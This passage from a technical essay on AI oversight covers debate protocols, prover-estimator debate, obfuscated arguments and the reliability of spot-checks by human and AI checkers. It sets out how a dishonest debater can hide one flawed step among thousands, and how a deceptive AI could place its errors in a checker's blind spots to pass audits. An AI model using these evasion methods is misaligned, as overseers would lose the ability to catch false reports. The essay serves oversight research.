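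Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two questions at the bottom are the same, a checker who is right with probability 1 − δ has to ask the oracle at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d questions. This count includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't contradict the single query in cross-examination. Bob can ask fewer questions only if he knows something about how the judge answers that he didn't learn by asking.

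Following the rules is the best strategy for each debater on each individual question, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol for the same kind of problem, guarantees correct results only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy there may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

### What has to be true of Bob

All these protocols are zero-sum, so training rewards each model for beating the other, but this doesn't guarantee that either will try to win when it matters. If both models would rather see the drug approved, Bob can object to study 7, which is sound, and the expert will accept the false review. In the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, no human judges anything after training. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so a false answer gets through if Bob stays silent. An evaluator can plant false judgements in some records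 and count how often Bob reports them, though a model that recognises the test may behave differently.

The cross-examination protocol also requires Bob to carry out every step of the computation and predict the expert's judgements accurately, though it allows Alice to be far more powerful than he is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much of AI systems and ask whether approximate predictions would be enough.

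One debate can replace many random checks even if Bob misses some errors. If a single false judgement decides a review of 1,000 studies, and Bob is trying to win and finds such errors half the time, one debate is as likely to catch the error as 500 random checks. Adding sixty random checks raises the number of judgements from 1 to 61 but, if Bob's success doesn't depend on which studies the auditor draws, lowers the chance of missing the error only from 50% to 47%. The sample is more useful as a safeguard in case Bob isn't trying to win, provided that a false verdict needs many errors.

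Random sampling has an advantage over a dishonest Bob when the expert makes mistakes. Suppose that Alice's review is correct but the expert would misjudge 1% of the studies. A random check lands on one of these about once in a hundred times. Bob can predict which ten they are and object to one of them every time, so Alice loses despite being right. The deterministic theorems rule this out by assuming that the oracle is always correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a debate can tolerate wrong answers to a small set of questions.

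The opponent's greatest advantage over a random sample is knowing where the error is. In the drug review, Bob can find it by judging each study himself and comparing his results with Alice's. This works because Alice's record is short enough for Bob to repeat and he can work out the answer at each step. If Alice's argument is too large, or its claims are too hard to assess, Bob may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to say which step is wrong.

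## What if nobody can locate the error?

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither can find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument. Bob can only guess which step of such an argument to challenge.

### Physics questions with hidden flaws

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges hired online. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easier physics problem wrong, so the judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem being debated. In each round the debaters made claims and objected to each other's, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

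Dishonest debaters could dodge questions or change what a word meant halfway through. Barnes and Christiano closed these loopholes with stricter rules, including cross-examination. Because a human debater can't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered in the debater's place.

Obfuscated arguments remained possible after all these changes. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. There seemed to be no easier way to find the flaw than checking every claim. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could do better, so the evidence consists of the arguments and the failure of the people who wrote them to find a shortcut.

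To build such an argument, Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends both claims the same way. After many rounds, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

A version in formal logic shows exactly how well this hides the flaw. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and claims:

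- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, but neither debater knows which. To defend either claim, which we can call X, Alice picks another undecided statement B and replaces X with "if B, then X" and "if that conditional is true, then X". Both are true if X is true, and exactly one is false if X is false. After h rounds she has 2^h claims and still only one false one, so a judge who checks a random claim finds it correct with probability

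$$1-2^{-h}.$$

Ten rounds give 1,024 claims and a probability of 99.9%.

Almost every checked claim in this kind of flawed argument is correct, compared with every checked claim in an honest one. Honest arguments can also be just as long and depend just as much on every step. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. On the bottom-level claim where the debaters disagreed most, their confidence levels were about 100% and 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to ask.

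### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. If Bob knows which one, the judge needs to check only that step. If he has no idea, he names a step at random, the judge almost always finds it correct, and Alice wins 999 out of 1,000 debates with a false conclusion. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge has to check 950 steps, as many as without Bob. In the halving protocol, Bob likewise has to guess at random which half contains the error.

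Clean checks also tell the judge very little. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be flawless or to contain one flaw. After 60 clean checks, the probability that it is flawless is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.94}\approx 51.5\%.$$

If the judge instead sided with Bob whenever he said there must be a mistake somewhere, Bob could defeat any honest argument of this length by saying the same thing.

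Obfuscation works only if Bob can't judge every step himself. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime. Alice says it is prime and supports this with two claims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. She chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number.

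Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because Bob can explain that factoring is hard and testing for primality is easy. In the physics debates he may have no such explanation. An expert who has solved many problems may feel that Alice's approach makes things messy, but a layperson can't check that feeling.

They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random search would expose a false one, either because the argument is small enough to search or because a false conclusion would need many flaws. Random spot-checking works without any debate under these same conditions. Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle every problem in the complexity class PSPACE. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, whose proofs are short enough to write out and check using random choices.

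The arguments can still be much longer than a person could read, since an AI system can check far more steps. In the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's update, a reader proposed that the debaters write out their arguments in full and then quote from each other's. This works when the whole argument fits within the debaters' resources, and the 2023 pointing protocol relies on the same idea. The original hope, however, was that debaters could explore a few branches of an argument far too large to write down.

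Amplification trees have a similar weakness. A tree may contain a question that the AI assistants can't answer. If such a tree has a wrong verdict, an auditor may have to unpack all of it to tell it from a good one.

### Detecting an error without finding it

A probabilistically checkable proof avoids this problem because its verifier doesn't have to find the faulty step. In the encoded drug review, one false running verdict at step 700 broke an equation at about 98% of points, so the verifier could detect that something was wrong by checking a random point.

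It makes no difference whether the prover knows about the mistake, because a false claim has no proof that usually passes. If Alice had not known about her mistake at step 700, she would have discovered it while encoding her record, because the division that produces one of the tables would have left a remainder.

In a formal dispute, the judge can therefore ask both debaters for an encoded proof, and only the debater who is right can supply a valid one. For RSA-2048, Bob can encode a run of the primality test together with a proof that the test is reliable. Alice has no valid proof to encode, and her invalid one would be too long to write down because it would have to cover about 10^308 possible factors.

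This solution doesn't work for the physics debates. The judge decides whether a claim about an iceberg follows from two others, so there is no formula to encode. The flaw stays in one place, and someone has to check that place to find it.

### Doubt in place of a pointer

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. He no longer has to name a false step, only to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator, and a debate goes as follows:

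1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes". A trusted random draw turns his probability into a "yes" or "no", and Alice earns a small initial reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. They may depend on one another, so he can say that exactly one subclaim is false without knowing which.
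4. Another random draw turns these probabilities into answers, and a fixed rule combines them into an answer to the claim above. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses the subclaim for the next round. At the bottom, a person judges the last one, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgement.

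Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise from round to round, so if Bob gains from a lie early on, he loses more when Alice exposes it later.

Under the old rules, Alice won nearly every debate with the argument that has 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw. Under the new rules, Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 99.9%, and says that exactly one step is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average of zero.

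Suppose instead that all 1,000 steps are correct and a dishonest Bob says the same thing. Alice picks any step, says that 99.9% is too low, and gains 0.001 every time. This deters Bob only if he gained less than 0.001 by denying the conclusion, so the initial reward has to be tiny. Bob can cast complete doubt on an argument like this by doubting each step very slightly, and the protocol needs to limit this.

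### The stability condition and the theorem

Let z* be the correct answers to the subclaims, z the answers drawn from Bob's probabilities, and M the rule that combines them. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every set of probabilities Bob might give,

$$\Pr[z_i\neq z_i^*]\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z)\neq M(z^*)]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

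In words, if Bob puts at most 1% doubt on each subclaim, he can create at most ρ% doubt about the conclusion. The smallest possible ρ is the fractional block sensitivity that Li and colleagues use in their debate protocol. As before, it is 1,000 for a claim that 1,000 steps are all correct, and just under 4 for a claim that most of 99 papers are in favour, when 66 are. To deny that majority with certainty, Bob would have to put an average of about 26% doubt on the 66 papers, and Alice could easily show he was wrong about one of them.

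Bob's doubts may be correlated, which can make the conclusion far more doubtful than any single answer. Suppose an argument rests on 1,000 answers in 100 groups of ten, and its conclusion fails only if all ten answers in some group are wrong. If each answer is independently wrong 1% of the time, the conclusion almost never fails. But if Bob claims that one group, chosen at random, is entirely wrong, he gives each answer only a 1% chance of being wrong and the conclusion a 100% chance of failing, so ρ is 100. The 2025 definition of stability limited the error in each answer's probability given the earlier answers, and would have counted this argument as stable. A 2026 revision corrected the definition.

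For the theorem, let A(x) be Alice's answer to a question x, L(x) the correct answer, and V Alice's total reward. The argument has d levels of splitting with q subclaims per split, and the question has length n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that one strategy available to Alice answers the question and every subclaim correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions, and that the argument is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then Alice has a strategy that, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions and against every possible Bob, earns

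$$\mathbb{E}[V]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}.$$

- **Soundness.** For every strategy available to Alice and every η > 0, there is a Bob who holds her average reward over all questions to

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\ <\ \frac{\Pr[A(x)=L(x)]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta.$$

This Bob is a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) that may consult Alice's strategy at each gate. Soundness does not require stability, and it holds even if nobody can answer the subclaims, so it also covers obfuscated arguments. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256 on nearly every question. An Alice who is right 60% of the time averages at most 60% of that, plus η.

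The developer can therefore judge from Alice's average reward whether training has worked, provided Bob is playing well. This requires η to be much smaller than the honest reward, and Bob's size grows with 1/η². Bob's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, because he must assign a probability to every combination of answers. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, but 99 have about 6 × 10^29, so Alice would have to split a vote among 99 papers into several smaller votes.

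The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. The proof constructs him by gradient descent, but each step uses the correct answers, which nobody has. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it can justify rewarding models this way during training but doesn't ensure that the verdict of one particular drug review is correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that Alice answers almost all questions correctly at any approximate equilibrium in which she fixes her strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can. The proof assumes that the argument is stable and answerable on nearly all questions. For training, they recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

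### Stable steps, robust records

Random spot-checking needs ε-robustness, which, like stability, rules out conclusions that depend on a few fragile steps. Robustness concerns the share of wrong answers in the whole record, while stability concerns each combining step separately. The honest reward in the table follows from the theorem, with ρ rounded up to 4 for the papers.

| Argument | Bottom-level judgements | ρ at each step | Levels | Honest reward |
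|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes among 99 papers, 66 in favour | 970,299 | 4 | 3 | 1/256 |
| Majorities of three, split two to one | 729 | 2 | 6 | 1/128 |
| "Every step is correct", split into halves | 1,024 | 2 | 10 | 1/2,048 |

In the tree of majorities, one false judgement among 729 can reverse the verdict, so the record is far from robust. It is still fairly stable, because whenever Bob doubts a claim, at any level, he must doubt at least one of its subclaims at least half as much.

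The protocol saves nothing for the argument in which every step must be correct. A Bob who guesses at random finds a single flaw in one debate out of 1,024, so the reward of 1/2,048 is no better than guessing. Stability is useful when ρ^(d+1) is much smaller than the number of judgements at the bottom.

A robust record can also contain an unstable step, such as an exact tally in the drug review. If Alice supports the tally of the first 700 studies by listing 700 judgements, ρ is 700 for that step, even if the final majority is safe.

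The two conditions also protect against different mistakes. A random spot-check may accept a false verdict if the record isn't robust, whereas an honest Alice may fail to earn her reward for a true one if the argument isn't stable. Instability therefore makes prover-estimator debate less useful, but it doesn't by itself help a dishonest Alice.

Alice can sometimes make an unstable argument stable by replacing each judgement with a vote among several pieces of evidence. For example, she could support a claim about a program with many tests instead of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if the pieces are sufficiently independent, meaning that each almost always points to the truth whatever the others show. Ten studies that reanalyse the same faulty data, for instance, would all support a false claim. The method's safety therefore depends on independence, which the protocol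 can't check and the judge has to verify some other way.

### A safety case with an empty box

In a safety case, a developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, and the sketch lists what would have to be true for this training to keep the agent mostly honest.

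One requirement is a protocol in which obfuscated arguments don't win. The sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that expands every argument and counterargument and has judges assess every branch. This procedure would expose an obfuscated argument because someone would eventually reach the flawed step. A real debate follows only one branch, so the developer must prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full procedure.

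Buhl and colleagues hoped that prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, would supply this proof. They still listed avoiding obfuscated arguments as an open problem, along with whether the debaters could be efficient enough. The developer would also have to show that small changes in the probabilities don't alter the full procedure's conclusions. Buhl and colleagues left the box for this evidence blank in their sketch because they weren't sure how to support the claim. They point out that the protocol should return no answer to an unstable question instead of a false one. That is safe, but of little use if most research questions are unstable.

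Prover-estimator debate also has a known loophole. Alice, the prover, could define a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next, so that each looks correct but together they don't support the conclusion. Cross-examination can expose this by questioning separate copies of Alice about what the term means. The protocol doesn't include cross-examination, and combining the two is another open problem.

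Barnes responded to the new protocol in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She was impressed by the technical work and considered the formalisation a big accomplishment, but she didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. She added that Brown-Cohen and Irving had said as much, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. The theorem supports her caution because an honest Alice needs an argument with stable steps and subclaims she can answer, and the experts in the 2020 experiments often knew the right answer without having such an argument.

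Experiments so far provide little evidence about how often the problem arises with AI debaters. According to Buhl and colleagues, most earlier debate experiments used one set of reading-comprehension questions and simple protocols with few levels of splitting, which gave a model little opportunity to hide a flaw in a large argument. The questions they list as still needing tests include whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted and whether stability is a problem in practice.

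Researchers ran what they describe as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with gradient-based training, using long multiple-choice reasoning problems with known answers. The training failed in ways they traced to violated assumptions of the theory, and they concluded that a lack of scale was not the only cause. They blame a mismatch between the equilibrium the theorem describes and the way language models learn. Developers can't yet assume that ordinary training will produce the Bob whose existence the theorem guarantees, though one test doesn't show that the protocol will always fail.

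## How reliable are the local checks that people and models make?

So far, the expert in the drug review has recognised every wrong judgement on rereading the study. Suppose instead that the expert catches 70% of the wrong judgements and objects to 2% of the correct ones. If 5% of the AI's judgements are wrong, each random check raises an alarm with probability

$$0.05\times 0.70+0.95\times 0.02=5.4\%,$$

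and 60 checks raise about 3.2 alarms on average. A record with no errors at all still raises 1.2. The expert therefore can't reject a record because of a single alarm, since 70% of flawless records would fail.

### How many alarms are too many?

The auditor has to set a limit before starting. With 60 checks, the two error rates are:

| Reject at | Flawless records rejected | Bad records accepted |
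|---|---|---|
| 1 alarm | 70% | 4% |
| 2 alarms | 34% | 16% |
| 3 alarms | 12% | 36% |
| 4 alarms | 3% | 59% |

Whatever the limit on alarms, at least one of the two rates stays above 30%. Both rates fall below 5% with 340 checks and a limit of 12 alarms, but an infallible expert needed only about 60 checks to get both below 5%.

To choose the limit, the auditor also needs to know how often the expert errs. If the false-alarm rate is really 5%, the expert will raise three alarms on average in 60 checks of a flawless record, about as many as for the bad record before. The auditor can't tell whether the alarms come from a fussy expert or a bad record without first testing the expert on judgements whose correctness is already known.

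Noise is most harmful under the strict rule. One false judgement among 1,000 raises the expected number of alarms in 60 checks from 1.20 to 1.24, too small a difference to notice. Even an expert who reread all 1,000 studies would raise about 20 false alarms and have a 30% chance of missing the real error.

A cheaper remedy than hundreds of extra checks is to have a second person look at every alarm. If that person always settles it correctly, only the misses matter, and the chance that k checks expose no real error is

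$$(1-c\,\varepsilon)^k,$$

where c is the catch rate. For the bad record this is 12% after 60 checks and just under 5% after 85, and the second reader has to settle fewer than five alarms on average. The number of checks for 95% detection becomes about 3/(cε). *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) arrives at matching figures for showing that fewer than 5% of a benchmark's transcripts have a problem. Its estimates are about 75 transcripts for human reviewers who catch 80% of problems and 120 for a program that catches half.

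Some proposals leave out the catch rate, the share of failures that a checker recognises. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure when a quarter of the audited items would fail. If the auditor recognises only 70% of failures, reaching the same 99% chance takes 24 audits.

Even with the second reader, the auditor needs a limit, because honest records contain errors too. Suppose a verdict stays correct when up to 5% of the judgements are wrong, and an honest AI gets 1% wrong. An auditor who makes 85 checks and rejects after one confirmed error would reject this honest record 45% of the time.

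In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs with human ones. Two experts with mathematical training reviewed all 29 proofs that the judge had flagged as wrong and confirmed that 26 were wrong. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a more extensive human one and flagged a missing case that the theorem didn't require. The experts also rechecked a random 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge had classified as taking a different route from the human proof. A sample this small can't establish much on its own, since the error rate could still be about 15% even if all 18 classifications were correct.

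### A verifier who makes mistakes

The theorems in earlier sections mostly define correctness by human judgement. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead treats the human as a verifier who can make mistakes. In its example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random, and asks the AI for the entries needed to check it.

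Their guarantee against false claims rests on two numbers for each round:

- q is the most often that a correctly performed check can pass a false claim. With 100 requirements, at least one of which fails, q is 99%.
- c is the least often that the person performs the check correctly.

A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1-c\,(1-q).$$

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ and rejects it as soon as a check fails. If the claim is false, the score can't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, whatever the AI answers.

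Each round multiplies a true claim's guaranteed chance of acceptance by c and by the probability that the AI gives an adequate answer. An extra check therefore gives a true claim another chance to fail, although it also makes it harder for a false claim to pass.

This trade-off can be severe. For the schedule with 100 requirements, δ = 5% and c = 90%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance of accepting a perfectly good schedule is 0.9 to the power 332, which is less than one in a quadrillion. The real chance could be higher, for example if most of the organiser's mistakes are passing bad entries. To guarantee a 95% chance of acceptance, the organiser could make no more than about one mistake in 5,800 checks, even if the AI always answered adequately. In the drug review, the top row of the table of alarm limits corresponds to rejecting at the first failed check.

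Smaller checks help if they are much easier to do. Zhang and colleagues consider a person checking a product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The person can either multiply the matrices again in full or run five quick tests on random combinations of the columns, each with at least an even chance of exposing a wrong product. In their example, the person does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product may pass 6.2% of the time. The person does each quick test correctly about 99.1% of the time, and a wrong product passes all five at most 3.3% of the time. But these success rates are assumptions. If the full multiplication were half as demanding in their model, its error bound would fall to 3.4%, and both methods would meet the 5% error target.

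The simulations used a second AI model, not a person, as the verifier. When a model was told to defend a wrong answer to a graduate-level science question, a smaller model from the same company accepted the answer in 6.1% of 198 cases. The rate was 9.1% when the first model was also told that its opponent was smaller and that it should stay convincing, but the difference could be chance. When the same pair worked on harder questions with no instruction to deceive, the verifier accepted 32% of the false initial answers without a change and 25% of the true ones, so its acceptance was no evidence of correctness. These verifiers chose their own questions and didn't follow the scoring rule, so the results don't test the theorems.

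### Checking proofs step by step

Mathematical proofs written in prose are the best-studied case, because experts can usually settle which steps are wrong. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by three AI models to 80 Olympiad-level problems. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps, and reviewers went over the labels three more times. The first pass took about 90 minutes per solution, or ten minutes per step. The annotators marked 780 steps as wrong.

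Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 AI checkers on these steps. The last two columns below give figures for four of them, calculated the same way as for the drug review.

| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Alarms in 60 checks, no errors | Alarms in 60 checks, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% | 7.1 | 9.1 |
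| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.1 | 1.4 |

These are 2025 models, and stronger ones have appeared since, but the table shows that weaker checkers fail by approving nearly everything. GPT-4.1 looks reliable when tested only on correct steps. Earlier benchmarks didn't reveal this problem because their material was easier. One specialised checker scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, but 37.3 on the same task with the new problems.

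GPT-5's 78.7% catch rate probably overstates how well it would do in a spot-check. The annotators counted a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake, and GPT-5 saw the entire solution. A local check takes a step's inputs as given, so it would pass many steps that build on earlier mistakes. When Pandit and colleagues asked for the first wrong step, GPT-5 found it in 63% of the flawed solutions.

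Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, test something much closer to a local check. A model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. Barkallah and colleagues run this eight times with GPT-5.4 mini and count a step as wrong if any run flags it. On the *Hard2Verify* solutions, this method finds around 90% of the wrong steps, about as many as the same model finds by reading each whole solution eight times.

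Research papers are harder to check. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. Checking each paper module by module worked clearly better than reading it whole, but still missed about 40% of the errors. Acting on any single objection also raises the false-alarm rate, from 2% for one run to 15% over eight independent runs.

Smaller tests have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI agent that checked each step found the flaw in all ten invalid proofs and passed eight of eleven valid ones. Catching all ten isn't conclusive, because an agent that catches only 75% of flawed proofs would do so about one time in eighteen. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used simpler proofs in a partly formal notation. DeepSeek-Reasoner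 passed 28 of 53 faulty proofs, while DeepSeek-V3 reported errors in all 247 correct ones.

Much less is known about people. There seems to be no published figure for how often experts catch errors when checking single steps of a long prose argument, which is the number an auditor would need most. The closest evidence is on how often experts agree, and it comes from *IMProofBench* (2025), in which several people independently graded AI-written answers to 43 research-level questions. Across 144 pairs of judgements, the graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. Two graders who each mislabelled 21% of the answers at random would also agree about 67% of the time. The people who normally grade these answers know their own questions better, so they may do better.

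Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment in which Saunders and others showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. None of these results suggests that people or models can reach the 99% certainty that judges often needed in the physics debates.

### The reviewer who saw the bug

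Code review is the most common form of step-level checking outside mathematics, and a reviewer can find an error and still approve the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that look plausible but are wrong, with 90 reviews for each model and effort level. At high effort, Haiku, the smallest of the three models, accepted the wrong patch in 28 of the 90, and in 16 of those 28 it had named the defect. It may have treated the behaviour in question as not required by the task, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

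A checker who records only "pass" or "fail" leaves out any concerns they had. It is better to have the checker list every concern and let someone else decide which ones matter, though this will also raise more false alarms.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who were given AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews had shifted their attention. This is a reason to have the expert in a spot-check write down a judgement before seeing the AI's reasons.

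### Right alone, wrong in context

The error rates so far concern steps that a careful reader could recognise as wrong, but some errors lie in how steps fit together. Suppose one entry in the drug review reports that 4% of the patients in study 412 had side effects, counting only those who needed hospital treatment. Another entry concludes that the drug meets the safety standard because only 4% of patients had side effects, although the standard counts side effects of every kind. Someone who checks either entry alone will pass it, because the first is accurate by its own definition and the second follows from the figure it uses.

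This breaks the assumption that a false conclusion makes at least one local check fail. The assumption holds by construction in Dinur's constraint graphs, because the checks together express the whole claim. In the example, no check compares the two definitions, so none fails, and neither a larger sample nor an infallible expert who sees one entry at a time would find the error. Similarly, a long series of slightly biased estimates, as in the debates that Holland and colleagues studied, can pass every single-step check, with the bias showing up only over many steps.

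*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on five short programs, each of which breaks a convention of its field that the code doesn't mention. One calculates part-year insurance premiums by dividing by 365 days, but the industry convention is to use the actual number of days. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. Five programs are too few to estimate a general rate, but the reason for the misses is clear enough, since nothing in the code looks wrong to a reviewer who doesn't know the convention.

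Missing context can also cause false alarms. In the test with 21 research-level proofs, the agent rejected one because the proof divided by numbers that could be zero under the stated definition. The human expert had accepted it because those numbers are always positive in practice.

The obvious remedy is to give the checker more context. Barkallah and colleagues use modules that must state their premises, so a checker can compare an earlier result with how a later step uses it. In one example, a lemma shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step cites the lemma as if it showed that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. A checker who sees only the later step might accept this, but one who also has the lemma's exact wording can see the mistake.

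For the drug review, every entry that mentions side effects would have to repeat the definition. This works when the format's designer knows which definitions matter. Repeating them also makes the entries longer, and models tend to do worse on longer inputs. Barkallah and colleagues prove that the text needed for each check doesn't have to grow with the length of the proof if every module is short, cites few others, and inherits its assumptions through a short chain. Few debates or amplification trees come in that form, so someone has to rewrite them. A model doing this may fix or omit a flaw in the original, so the auditor has to check the rewriting too.

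### Errors that nobody catches

A catch rate of 70% can mean either that an expert has a 70% chance of noticing any given error, or that the expert always notices seven kinds of error out of ten and never notices the other three. If the AI's errors are a random mixture of all ten kinds, both types of expert do equally well, and 85 checks expose a bad record about 95% of the time.

A dishonest AI that knows the second expert's weaknesses will make all 50 of its errors of the three kinds the expert can't detect. The record then passes 85 checks, 340 checks, or a complete rereading of all 1,000 studies. The formula (1 − cε)^k works only if c holds for the errors in the record, and here c is zero. Zhang and colleagues require their bound to hold after every possible exchange with any AI, including one whose accurate answers make the person's check harder. All the benchmarks above report average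 success rates, which don't establish that the bound holds in every case.

The benchmarks contain signs of shared blind spots. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had a model review each solution eight times and accepted it only if no review found a substantive error. Human annotators still found substantive errors in 7.5% of the accepted solutions. If each review had an independent 50% chance of catching such an error, only one flawed solution in 256 would have been accepted.

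Different kinds of checker can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised scoring models from other companies. The language models repeated nearly all of one scoring model's confident mistakes, even when they had more time to reason. As an earlier section showed, majority voting does little to correct shared errors.

Checks are less reliable when the checker shares the prover's blind spots. The proof grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) runs on OpenAI's o3 model, and it misgraded 28.9% of o3's solutions, compared with 23.3% of Gemini's. A shared weakness could explain the gap, but o3's mistakes might also be harder for anyone to find. Pandit and colleagues similarly found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when looking for errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also did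 worst on Gemini's solutions, so self-checking can't be the whole explanation.

Blind spots are harder to see when reviewers confer before they vote. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate among AI judges of computer code removed most of their disagreement, and it warns against treating the resulting unanimity as a sign of reliability. The debate theorem with probabilistic answers does not protect against blind spots, because it defines the correct answer as whatever share of raters would object.

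An auditor can look for blind spots by planting errors of many kinds and measuring the catch rate for each kind separately. The formula should use the lowest rate. If reviewers catch 70% of errors overall but only 20% of errors in the choice of control group, a record with 5% wrong judgements needs about 300 checks instead of 85. To show that reviewers catch at least 95% of one kind of error, the auditor must plant 59 errors of that kind, and the reviewers must find them all. The auditor should also have another AI try to invent errors that the reviewers miss, since a dishonest prover may do the same. These tests can't reveal blind spots for kinds of error that nobody thinks to plant.

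### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that spot-checks debate transcripts or amplification trees at random and measures how often this exposes a false conclusion. Guan and colleagues come closest with their test of a one-prover protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. Their oracle is a small image classifier that takes only six pixels of a picture as input at a time. The computation applies the classifier to between 256 and 67 million of these six-pixel sets and outputs whether most of them look like a particular digit, such as 5.

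Guan and colleagues used only pictures for which the correct digit won and the result was reasonably robust. At every size, changing the result typically required changing about 30% of the oracle's answers. The verifier therefore needed only 74 to 80 oracle answers, however many the computation had used, to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. This bound on the chance of error comes from the theorem. The experiment used only honest provers, so it measured how much work checking takes but didn't test how often checking catches lies.

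The oracle also couldn't make a mistake in this test, because the protocol defines its answers as correct. Judged against the real digits, the classifier's answers are right for only 59.4% of random six-pixel views.
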